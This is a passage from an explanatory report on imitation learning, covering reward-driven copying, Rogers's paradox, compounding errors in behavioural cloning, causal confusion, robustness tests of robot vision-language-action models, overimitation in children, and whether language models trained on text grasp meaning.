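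Triesch proposes that the same reward could make an infant copy speech. The infant first hears a lot of her native language, and her auditory system adapts to it. When she babbles, the same system encodes her own voice. A sound that resembles the language is easier to encode, so it brings more reward, and she makes it more often. This could guide her to sounds she has never produced, whereas learning by association only links sounds she already makes to the movements that produce them.

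Silence is the easiest thing to encode, so an infant with only this reward might never vocalise. Triesch suggests measuring the quality of the encoding relative to how much information the sound contains, or adding another motive, such as a wish to communicate. An infant who babbled too much too early might adapt to her own babble and find that rewarding instead. To avoid this, she would need to hear plenty of speech first, or stop adapting while she vocalises. An adult's "ah" also differs in pitch from a baby's, so it isn't obvious why adapting to one would make the other easy to encode.

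The article presents no model of speech learning and no data. It predicts that a songbird's reward signals will be higher when his song sounds more like his father's. The later recordings of dopamine in young finches are broadly consistent with this, but they would fit equally well if the bird were comparing his singing with a stored song. Triesch calls the difference between the two accounts subtle and expects that it may be hard to tell them apart in experiments.

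In practice, this proposal comes close to an imitation reward. The auditory system works much like Ho and Ermon's discriminator, since it learns what the demonstrator sounds like and then scores the learner. Unlike in Ho and Ermon's method, nobody picks the demonstrator, so the infant's sounds will drift towards whatever she has heard most, which could be her mother or a television.

### Copying because it wins points

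The simplest possibility is that ordinary reinforcement learning produces copying whenever it helps with a task. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a grid world where agents earn points for visiting several goals in the right order and lose points for visiting one out of order. The order is hidden from the novice, which shares the world with experts that follow it but gets no reward for resembling them.

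In most circumstances, standard agents ignored the experts. Such an agent learns only from its own rewards. If an expert walks from the first goal to the second while the novice stands in a corner, the novice gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce watching. The novice has to follow an expert by accident and be rewarded for it before training can make following more likely. An agent that can easily find the answer by itself will often do that first.

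Ndousse and colleagues made the order hard for an agent to find alone, partly through the penalties, and also trained the agent to predict what it would see after its next action. Experts move around in the agent's field of view, so it can't predict well without keeping track of them. With both changes, agents learned to use the experts and acquired skills that agents trained alone did not. They could also take cues from experts in unfamiliar environments, where agents trained by imitation learning did poorly.

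However, an agent can come to depend on its expert. When the team mixed social training with periods of solo training, agents kept what they had learned and used it without the expert. They also outperformed agents that had trained alone from the start.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, extended this to simulated three-dimensional worlds with obstacles and uneven ground. The task was again to visit goals in a hidden order. By the end of training, which used no human data, an agent could follow a human player in a new world and continue on the route after the player had left.

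They measured how much an agent gains from an expert by comparing three scores: the agent's score when the expert stays throughout (*F*), when the expert leaves halfway (*H*), and when there is no expert (*S*). With *E* as the expert's own score, the measure is

½ × (*F* − *S*)/*E* + ½ × (*H* − *S*)/*E*

If the expert scores 10, an agent that follows it perfectly but cannot score without it gets 10, 5 and 0, so the measure is 0.75. An agent that follows perfectly and remembers what the expert did gets 10, 10 and 0, which gives 1. An agent that ignores the expert gets the same score each time, which gives 0.

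The agent needed a memory, an expert to watch, and an additional objective that trained it to predict where the expert was relative to itself. When the team removed any one of these, the agent did not learn to imitate. The expert also had to disappear at unpredictable moments during training, because otherwise agents learned to follow it but had little reason to remember the route. The worlds had to vary and become harder as the agent improved, or its ability did not carry over to demanding new worlds.

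The last ingredient also made copying stay useful. When the team trained an agent on a fixed range of fairly easy worlds, it first learned to follow, then to remember, and eventually to work out the order of the goals by trying them itself. Its score kept rising while the measure of imitation fell towards zero. The agent stopped copying because it no longer needed to. An agent with a large imitation reward would have been slower to stop.

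These results make "emergent" copying look less spontaneous than the word suggests. The designers didn't reward the agents for resembling the experts, but they put agents that explored alone at a disadvantage, provided competent experts and trained the agents to keep track of them. Parents arrange some of these conditions too, which may be why copying seems to come so easily to children.

### Why demonstrators are worth copying

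Copying others can spare an individual the mistakes they made while learning. But the person copied may have been wrong, or the world may have changed since. In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) held a computer tournament to find out which of 104 submitted strategies did best. In each round, a simulated individual could try out a new behaviour to learn its value, observe another individual, or perform a behaviour it already knew. Only performing brought a payoff, and the value of each behaviour could change without warning. Individuals died at random, and those with higher payoffs left more offspring.

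The winning strategy, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing. Copying did well over a wide range of conditions, even when observers often made errors, because the individuals they observed performed the best behaviour they knew. Observers could therefore learn that behaviour without seeing the failures.

A small example shows how much this filter helps. Suppose each behaviour earns a whole number of points from 1 to 10, with each value equally likely. Trying one at random earns 5.5 points on average. A demonstrator who has tried three at random and performs the best of them earns 8.0 on average, and an observer can copy that behaviour in a single step. If demonstrators instead performed any of their three behaviours at random, copying would also earn 5.5 on average and have no advantage. A young finch benefits from a similar filter, because his tutor sings him a finished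 song and not the babble that led to it.

The winner, *discountmachine*, didn't copy constantly, either. Strategies earned nothing while learning, and the successful ones limited the time they spent on it. *Discountmachine* also gave less weight to old information, which might have gone out of date.

The strategies that did best in the tournament tended to produce lower average payoffs when everyone in a population used them. A copier does well among explorers but contributes few discoveries of its own.

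### When too many people copy

The anthropologist Alan Rogers had reached a related conclusion in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). In his model, explorers spend effort finding out what works, while copiers avoid that effort by imitating a random member of the previous generation. When the world changes, copiers may pick up behaviour that no longer works.

Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1, exploring always finds it but costs 0.4, and copying is free. In each generation the world has a 20% chance of changing, which makes all earlier behaviour wrong. Explorers then always earn 0.6. If *p* is the share of copiers, the chance *q* that a copier gets it right settles on average at

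*q* = 0.8 × (1 − *p*) / (1 − 0.8*p*)

since the world must have stayed the same and the copied person must have been right, either through exploring or by having copied someone who was.

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Explorer's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 (for the first copier) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 62.5% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
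| 80% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Some copying raises the population's average. But copying keeps spreading as long as copiers do better than explorers, until 62.5% of the population copies. At that point the two strategies do equally well, and the average is back at 0.60, the same as if nobody could copy. This is known as Rogers's paradox, in which easy copying spreads because it benefits individuals but leaves the population no better off.

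The paradox depends on copiers being unable to tell when a copied behaviour has stopped working. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, consider learners who copy first and explore only if the result is unsatisfactory. With the numbers above, and assuming that checking doesn't reduce the payoff, all of these learners end up with the right behaviour. Copying succeeds 80% of the time and they need to explore only the other 20%, so the average payoff is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The ability to drop a copied behaviour when it fails is part of understanding, and here it determines whether copying helps the population.

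In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) extend the model to people who learn from AI systems that have learned from people. They use simulations to compare what users, developers and regulators could do to improve what the whole society knows about a changing world. They also consider a feedback loop in which relying on AI weakens people's own ability to find things out.

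Rogers's arithmetic suggests why that loop would matter. If reliance on AI raised the cost of exploring from 0.4 to 0.5, the share of copiers would rise to 75%, and the average payoff would settle at 0.5 for both explorers and copiers, even though copiers don't bear that cost. This is only an illustration, and real AI systems can do things that Rogers's copiers can't, such as combining what many people know. Some AI systems can also run experiments, which would make them explorers.

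### Building it in or letting it emerge

If a designer has a good recording and wants one particular skill, an imitation reward is the more direct choice. DeepMimic learned a backflip from one short clip, though only after long practice, and another skill would need another round of training. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents needed no recordings, but they had to train alongside an expert in a large variety of worlds. They could then copy a new route from an unfamiliar demonstrator without further training.

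With an imitation reward, the designer normally decides whom the learner copies. A learner driven by its own learning progress can choose for itself, but it has to try each teacher before it can compare them, and it will choose the one it learns from fastest, even if what that teacher teaches is useless. Task reward is a better guide to who is worth copying, provided that the learner meets both good and bad demonstrators in training. If all of them are competent, it never has to learn to tell good demonstrators from bad ones.

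The approaches differ most in when copying ends. A fixed imitation reward is as large for the thousandth "hot!" as for the first. A progress drive stops rewarding the word once the learner has mastered it, whether or not anyone still needs the warning. It would also reward learning to copy a harmful habit, as long as the learner was improving. To keep the word in use where it helps, a designer would have to add a reward for preventing burns, and Kaplan and Oudeyer note that one can combine progress with other rewards in a weighted sum.

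Task reward comes closest to making copying last only while it is useful, but it can change the policy only during training. Suppose a designer trains a robot to follow a cook who is always right, and then stops training it. If the cook later reaches for the salt instead of the sugar, the robot will probably do the same, because checking the cook's choices never earned it more reward during training.

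## Copying actions without knowing what they are for

If a cook mistakenly reaches for the salt instead of the sugar, a robot that imitates her will copy the mistake. The robot can also go wrong when the cook makes no mistakes, because it may learn what she did without learning why she did it.

### Small slips

Suppose a robot learns to carry a pan of soup across a kitchen by behavioural cloning from recordings of a cook. The task takes 100 steps, and in situations that appear in the recordings, the robot picks the wrong action only once in a thousand steps. But the cook always held the pan level, so if the robot tips it slightly by mistake, it enters a situation the recordings don't cover. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, which tips the pan further.

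In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much this can cost. Let ε be the robot's error rate in the demonstrator's situations and H the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 (as good as the demonstrator) and 1 (completely spoiled). The chance that the robot makes its first slip at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers, so the slip spoils every remaining step, and there are at most H of those. Each step therefore adds at most ε × H to the expected cost, and over the whole task

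extra cost ≤ H × (ε × H) = εH²

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10 spoiled steps, or a tenth of the task. If the robot recovers at once, each slip spoils only one step, and the expected number of spoiled steps is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The bound is a little high even for a robot that never recovers, because a slip on the last step spoils only that step. Such a robot can expect to spoil about 4.9 steps. Long tasks are still much harder, because the bound grows with the square of the number of steps. If the walk across the kitchen takes 200 steps, the bound rises to 40 spoiled steps, while the expected number for a robot that recovers at once rises only to 0.2. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the square to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake.

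The policy would be 99.9% accurate on more recordings of the cook whether or not the robot could recover, so an engineer has to test it by letting the robot carry the pan.

### Asking the demonstrator

More recordings of perfect carrying wouldn't help much either, since they would contain few tipped pans. Dean Pomerleau had the same problem around 1990 with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van by copying human drivers. The drivers stayed in the middle of the lane, so the network had no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau shifted and rotated the camera images so that the van seemed to have strayed, and paired them with the steering that would correct it.

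In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a more general repair, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then tries the task itself. The demonstrator labels each situation the learner got into with what she would have done there. The trainer adds these labels to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. In a racing game, more demonstration laps did not improve cloning, because the laps were so alike. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

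How much this helps depends on whether mistakes can be undone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* measures this with a number, μ, the most harm one wrong action can do if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's bound then grows roughly with μεH rather than εH². For a tipped pan, μ might be 1, which gives a bound of 0.1. If the robot drops the pan on its first step, the cook's advice can't recover the soup, so μ is close to 100 and the bound is back at 10.

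The demonstrator also has to be available, and to know what she would do in situations she would never have got into. If the learner is a car, somebody has to let it make mistakes in traffic while it is only half trained.

The same work narrows the theoretical gap between learners that ask the demonstrator and learners that only watch. The older calculation assumes the same error rate per step however long the task is. But a longer demonstration contains more examples, and a policy that uses the same rule at every step can learn from all of them. With the logarithmic loss, the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run depends on the number of demonstrations, not on the length of the run. If that chance is 10%, the expected number of mistakes is at most 10 on a task of 100 steps and 20 on a task of 200. The older bound gives 40 for the longer task. Without further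 assumptions, asking the demonstrator can't improve on the newer bound.

This requires that the learner's network be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, and that the demonstrator always act the same way in the same situation. The experiments met the first condition by using the same network design for learner and demonstrator. Learners that copied a simulated walker or an Atari player did no worse on longer runs. Learners that had to close brackets in the right order did worse as the strings grew, because longer strings required a more complicated policy. A robot with only a camera probably can't represent a cook's policy exactly, because the cook can also feel the pan getting heavier on one side.

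Asking the demonstrator can still help if her first move is hard to predict but her way of correcting a wrong first move is simple. She never makes a wrong first move herself, so a learner that only watches doesn't see the correction and must master the hard move. If the learner can ask, it can get the first move wrong and learn from her how to correct it.

The newer theory is less encouraging about imitating physical movement. A policy that sets the angle of a wrist will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree, whereas one that chooses among words can match the demonstrator's choice exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step multiplied a deviation by 1.1, an error of one millimetre would reach about 12 centimetres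 after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100.

This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die away if nobody does anything. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections keep her own world steady but would destabilize the other, and the learner has too few demonstrations to tell which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but then the learner would not be imitating the expert. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control, or random control, eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

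The result covers learners whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and are either free of randomness or equally random in every situation. Robot builders often use other designs, such as policies that choose several actions at a time before observing again, or that draw actions from a more complicated distribution. Both changes reduced the errors in the simulation. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, which is close to what Pomerleau did by shifting his images. If the system is already unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth of errors in the worst case.

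### The brake light

Cloning can also fail before the learner has made any slip, because the learner has picked up the wrong reason for an action. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on and largely ignore pedestrians.

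For example, suppose a recording has 200 moments, the driver brakes once for 20 moments in a row, and the light shows whether she was braking a moment earlier. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong at only two moments, when she starts braking and when she stops, so it is right 99% of the time. A policy that relies on the view of the road might be right 97% of the time, because pedestrians are hard to spot and drivers vary in how early they react. Training therefore favors the policy that follows the light. But when that policy drives, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

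If the designer covers the dashboard, the policy has to use the road and drives better. The extra information made its driving worse because the brake light is an effect of braking and is easier to read than the cause. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem, although a learner with enough data and a flexible enough network could learn to use the road for the two moments when the light doesn't match the right action. The pedestrian's safety depends on those moments, but they are only 1% of the data, so they have little influence on the average loss.

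De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several simulated tasks by giving the learner the demonstrator's previous action, which in Atari games they printed on the screen as a number. Policies given the number predicted the demonstrator's actions in new recordings about as well as policies without it, but tended to play worse. Real designs often supply the same information by accident, because a policy given the last few seconds of input can usually infer what the driver was just doing. Felipe Codevilla and colleagues, also in 2019, described a case in simulated driving where stationary cars in the recordings mostly stayed stationary, so a policy given its own speed could stop at a light and fail to set off again.

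The repair relies on intervention, which means changing something to see what follows. De Haan and colleagues trained one policy that could use any subset of its inputs, such as the road without the light or the light without the road. They then either let the policy try the task with different subsets and compared the rewards, or asked the demonstrator what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions. A car that ignores the light would soon get more reward than one that ignores the road. DAgger can help for a similar reason. When the learner is driving and a pedestrian appears while the light is off, the demonstrator labels the situation "brake".

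All these repairs need something beyond the original recordings. Somebody has to supply a reward, answer questions or know which part of the picture to cover. Separating a camera image into inputs that one can switch off is hard, and a dashboard light is unusually easy to separate.

### Reaching for missing objects

Recent robot policies seem to show the same failures on a larger scale. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations. In LIBERO, a popular test, a simulated robot arm at a table has to do tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket.

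Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the standard test uses the same tasks as the training data, with objects moved so slightly that a person can't see the difference. Models that scored above 90% on it failed when the team made larger changes. When a can of alphabet soup replaced the salad dressing it was meant to pick up, the robot picked up the soup. When the bottle was removed and nothing replaced it, the robot closed its gripper on air where the bottle usually stood. When the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd", it still went for the salad dressing. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when instructed to do both.

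These are close to direct tests of understanding. The robot should leave out the grasping movement when there is nothing to grasp, and should recognise that a string of random letters is not an instruction.

*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) lists the published scores and those of its own model. The figures below are averages over four groups of ten tasks. OpenVLA and π0.5 are existing models, the latter from the company Physical Intelligence.

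| Change | OpenVLA | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects look different | 93% | 96% | 72% |
| Instruction reworded | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Objects swap places | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| New task | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| Different table | 68% | 53% | 86% |

A robot that replays a stored movement can do well on the first two rows, because the objects haven't moved and the task is the same, but not when objects swap places.

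The scores for new tasks are less reliable than they look. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's code takes the instruction from a file name, which doesn't change when the task does. Anyone who ran the test in the usual way would have given the robot the old instruction and marked it down for not doing the new task. They cite an independent run, reported in an online discussion rather than a reviewed paper, in which π0.5 received the new instruction and succeeded 26% of the time, which is still poor but much higher than 1%.

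They also ran π0.5 themselves in a simpler test, moving only the object that the robot had to pick up. Each score comes from 200 attempts:

| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

At 35 cm the object was out of the arm's reach in half the attempts, so the highest possible score was 50%. The drop could not have been predicted from the perfect score at zero. A difference of 14 centimetres should have little effect on a model that located the object and reached for it.

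RageVLA does better mainly because of two changes its developers made. From LIBERO's human demonstrations they generated about 130,000 new ones in simulation, nearly all with the furniture and objects in new places, so that memorizing a path was useless. They also gave the policy an explicit list of objects and positions. When they gave it a false list but left the camera images unchanged, its success on the original tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so it was acting on the listed positions. They did not test the two changes separately. They work for the company that built the model, tested it only in simulation, and say it doesn't understand goals outside its training. Its weakest result relative to the other models was on objects that look different, and appearance was the one feature they had not varied. This suggests that the policy learned to ignore whatever the designers varied.

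It is harder to say whether the models ignore their instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model called OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, and on one group of tasks it did about as well as before. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the soup. If one scene nearly always goes with one task in training, the scene predicts the demonstrator's movements as well as the words do, much as the brake light predicts braking. But the words do have some effect on OpenVLA-OFT, because adding distracting text to the instruction eliminated nearly all of its successes in a test by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *LIBERO-MOR*. Five of the seven models they tested kept 60% or more of their successes.

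Fei and colleagues also found that moving the camera cut the success rate of π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, from 94.2% to 15.8%, and starting the arm in a different pose cut it to 6.6%. The second result fits the theory of compounding errors well, because the demonstrations begin from much the same pose and an arm that starts elsewhere is off the demonstrated path from the first step.

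Tests from late 2026 show smaller but still substantial drops. Chen and colleagues applied 22 disturbances to seven models, and success fell from between 79% and 97% to between 40% and 63%. Blind copying does not explain all of that drop, since covering part of the camera's view would hinder anyone. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies that had scored between 64% and 98.5%. Changes made before the robot started reduced their averages to between 34% and 71%, and changes made while it was working reduced them by 26.5 points on average. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model, without extra training, falls only from 96.75% to 80% on the LIBERO-Plus tests. The best model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scores 87.8% on those tests overall, but 58.4% when the layout of the objects changes. Layout remains a weak point even for models that cope well with new wording or a noisy camera.

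Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original models had learned by rote. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, by a team that includes some of the same researchers, is more cautious and says that failures like these don't by themselves prove memorisation. A robot might see that the bottle has moved and still be unable to work out how to reach it. The false-list experiment is more informative because it changes a single input and shows whether the behaviour changes too. Nobody in these studies ran an equivalent experiment on the models that failed.

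### Children and useless steps

People copy useless actions too, and children do so more than chimpanzees. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then into a hole in the front, which reached the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees and the children copied both steps. When it was transparent, they could see that the stick in the top hole only hit a barrier. The chimpanzees mostly skipped that step, but the children kept doing it.

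Psychologists call this overimitation. It seems to support the LessWrong post's claim that humans have a stronger drive to imitate than chimpanzees, though the experiment provides no evidence about dopamine. By the definition of understanding used so far, the chimpanzees did better than the children, because they dropped a copied action that served no purpose.

In 2007 Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tried to stop children from copying useless actions. They first taught three- to five-year-olds to point out the silly parts of a demonstration, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing its lid, and praised them for it. The children could do this with familiar objects, but they still copied the useless steps on an unfamiliar puzzle box, even after being told to do only what was necessary, and even when they thought the experiment was over. They copied much less when the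 useless action involved a separate object that didn't touch the box. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children who watch an adult deliberately act on an unfamiliar object automatically take the action to be part of how the object works.

If that is right, overimitation is a causal mistake, somewhat like the brake light. Another explanation is that children think the useless step is part of doing the task properly. In 2012 Ben Kenward found that preschoolers who had learned a sequence with a useless step protested when a puppet left it out. This suggests that they had learned a rule, because children who only believed the box wouldn't open without the step should have been puzzled to see it open. Wanting people to follow such a rule is close to the wish to fit in that Byrnes describes. Each explanation may be true of some children, or of some boxes.

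In the puzzle-box experiments, the useful step is always among the actions the child copies, so copying everything works, and the child can fail only by leaving something out. An unnecessary action, such as tapping the box, takes only a second or two. A child in a new culture may face the same problem with many unfamiliar tools, most of which work in ways the child cannot see. But a robot that copies a grasping motion and closes its gripper on air has failed at its task.

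### Improving a wheel

Copying can also lead to better designs than anyone involved could explain. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. People took part in chains of five. Each person had five attempts, then passed the settings and speeds of the last two to the next person in the chain.

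The wheel rolls faster when its weights are near the hub, because less of its energy goes into spinning. It gets an extra push at the start when one weight is further out than the others, in the right position. The best design has to balance these two effects.

The wheels got faster along the chains, but when Derex and colleagues showed people pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, those at the ends of the chains did no better than those at the beginnings. Letting people write down a theory for their successors didn't make the wheels improve any more. Many of the theories covered only one of the two effects. People who received such a theory tended to learn more about that effect and less about the other, because the theory narrowed what they tried.

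The experiment shows that a group can improve a tool without understanding it any better, but not that understanding never helps. The wheel had only four settings, and participants got an accurate speed measurement after each attempt, so they could keep whatever worked without knowing why. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) studied a tool with a long history by interviewing Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, and found that they understood some aspects of their bows' mechanics but not others. Real traditions probably involve this kind of partial understanding.

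The people in the chains were told their speed after each attempt, so what they did was closer to copying followed by reinforcement learning. Robots that learn by plain behavioural cloning don't get that feedback.

### The poison in manioc

Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) makes the best-known argument for copying steps that seem pointless. One of its examples is manioc, or cassava, a root that feeds hundreds of millions of people. Bitter varieties release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid. They boil the liquid, but leave the solids for two more days before baking them. The work takes up a large part of the day.

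Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a sensible person who wanted to save time could try skipping the other steps. But the remaining cyanide can cause chronic poisoning, which damages the thyroid and nerves. This illness appears only after years, so it is hard to connect with a change in cooking. Henrich says that most people who carry out the process can't explain what each step is for.

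He contrasts this with Africa, where Portuguese traders introduced manioc from South America around the seventeenth century without the methods for processing it. People in many places there developed their own methods, but cyanide poisoning from manioc is still a health problem there.

The critical learners in Enquist and colleagues' model would do badly here, because they would have no reason to look for a better recipe than the shortened one. The chimpanzees' rule of skipping steps with no visible effect would be even worse.

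But manioc was chosen as an example because the tradition turned out to be right. Doctors in Europe copied bloodletting from their teachers for some two thousand years, and it harmed most of the patients who received it. Their results were also slow and confusing. When a patient recovered, the treatment seemed to have worked, and when one died, the illness could explain it. When results are hard to interpret, copying can preserve bad practices as well as good ones, and the person copying may have no way to tell them apart.

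### When copying blindly is safe

A learner that doesn't know what a step is for can still ask whether it is worth keeping. Keeping it makes sense if

chance that the step matters × harm from leaving it out > cost of doing it

Suppose an extra stage in preparing manioc takes an hour and has only a one in fifty chance of preventing an illness that would take up a thousand hours. Skipping the stage saves one hour but loses 20 on average. Tapping a puzzle box takes a second, so a child needs very little reason to do it. The calculation comes out differently for bloodletting, because the step itself may kill the patient.

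How likely a step is to matter depends on how the practice developed. If people who dropped the step fared worse and had fewer imitators, selection favoured keeping it, even if nobody understood why it helped. Such selection requires time, variation and consequences that fall on the people who copy, or at least on their neighbours. A recording of one cook has not been through this process, and she may lift the spoon at a certain moment because her phone rang rather than because it keeps the soup from sticking to the pot.

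Blind copying also requires the learner's circumstances to be close to the demonstrator's. The manioc recipe works in the same village with the same variety of root, and π0.5 picks up the bottle every time if it is in the usual place. The copy must also include everything that matters, and the Portuguese traders' copy did not. Even copying every visible movement isn't enough if the demonstrator was responding to something the learner can't perceive, such as the warmth of a radiator.

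The harm a mistake does depends on whether the learner can recover. A robot that can steady a slightly tipped pan can make many such mistakes without serious consequences. When a task has irreversible steps, a low error rate on the recordings gives little protection, and the designer needs demonstrations of near-misses or somebody ready to take over.

To take over at the right time, the expert needs some sign that the robot can't handle the situation. One approach, EnsembleDAgger (2019), trains several policies on the same demonstrations. They tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones, so the system hands control back to the expert when they disagree. This partly enables the system to detect missing knowledge, but it can fail if all the policies have learned the same shortcut. For example, if they have all learned to brake only when the brake light is on, they will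 agree not to brake when it is off, even if the car needs to stop.

Unlike the Tukanoan cooks, designers can remove a step or move an object thousands of times in simulation and see what happens, without waiting years or poisoning anyone. But this reveals a harm only if the simulator models it. In a simulated kitchen that modelled the taste of manioc but not the cyanide, a robot would learn that the two days of waiting were unnecessary.

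## Copying words without knowing what they mean

When a robot closes its gripper on air, anyone watching can see that it has failed. A system that copies words can fail without anyone noticing, because readers tend to find sense in a fluent sentence wherever it comes from. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much text there is. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

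"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as the observable part of language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. It represents this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends by it. One pair would match "hot!" with the aim of keeping somebody's hand off a stove. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* back to *i*, but a text supplies only *e*.

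### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because any plausible reply will do. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may be satisfied, since she assumes whoever wrote the reply meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus can't help her. When Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it answered, "You're not going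 to get away with this!"

Current models give sensible advice about bears, but this doesn't refute the argument, because the web is full of such advice and a model could be repeating it. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text might be enough. They reply that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner that picked up general rules could answer new messages after a finite amount of listening, and the thought experiment doesn't show that prediction can never produce such rules.

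Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever running a program or seeing what one outputs. They think it would be absurd to expect this model to work out what a new program does. They admit that the code includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input, but say that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret them. It isn't clear why the model would need this help. If a test states that add(3, 4) should equal 7, a model predicting the text has to predict the 7, and over thousands of such tests it will do better if it can add.

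The argument is also narrower than people sometimes assume. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than form, for example from text paired with photographs. Many current models have trained on images and on people's judgements of their answers, so the argument applies directly only to a base model trained on text alone.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, make a related argument that doesn't depend on what text can teach. They hold that language is something people do together, with their voices, gestures and pauses and with something at stake, and that no dataset can capture all of it. They compare language models to an Airbus, from which we learn nothing important about how hummingbirds fly. That may be right, but an Airbus can fly without flying as a hummingbird does. Patel uses the same comparison to argue the opposite, suggesting that supervised learning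 could be to human cultural learning as planes are to birds. If the question is whether a system can use "hot!" correctly at a radiator, it matters little whether it takes part in conversation as a person does.

### What people say and what happens

Sutton denies that a model of what people would say is a model of the world. In his interview with Patel, he added that a language model has nothing to check its output against. A robot that predicts a plate is cool can touch it and find out, but a language model gets no such feedback on whether a sentence was the right thing to say. Patel replied that a model will predict what the user is likely to say next if asked. Sutton didn't count this as a real prediction, because the model won't be surprised or change if the user says something else.

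Sutton's point about surprise is a fair criticism of a model that has stopped training, and it bears on whether such a model could learn a job while doing it. It doesn't show that the model's predictions are bad, since a printed tide table doesn't change after an error either, and it is usually right about the tide.

People write a great deal about what happened, so his claim that text teaches only what people say is also too strong. After "she put her hand on the lit plate and", the next words probably report an injury, and a model will predict them better if it captures something about what hot plates do to hands. This evidence is second-hand, and it is patchy because people tend to leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

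Patel argues that we should judge whether language models have a world model by their abilities. They can teach him biology or history flexibly and coherently, and he thinks people who deny that they have a world model are defining the term by how a system acquired it rather than by what the system can do. This report also defines understanding by abilities, but explaining biology is a weak test of them because textbooks explain it too. A better test would be whether a model can predict the consequences of an action in a situation that nobody has written about.

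The survey *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, a system in which a language model predicts in words what each possible click on a website would lead to before the system chooses one. This worked substantially better than reacting to the page directly, so language models can predict some consequences of actions. Their accuracy drops considerably when they simulate many steps ahead, because one error leads to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) adds that training on records of actions and their results can improve such predictions further, which suggests that text alone doesn't teach models everything about how the world responds.

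### A hidden board

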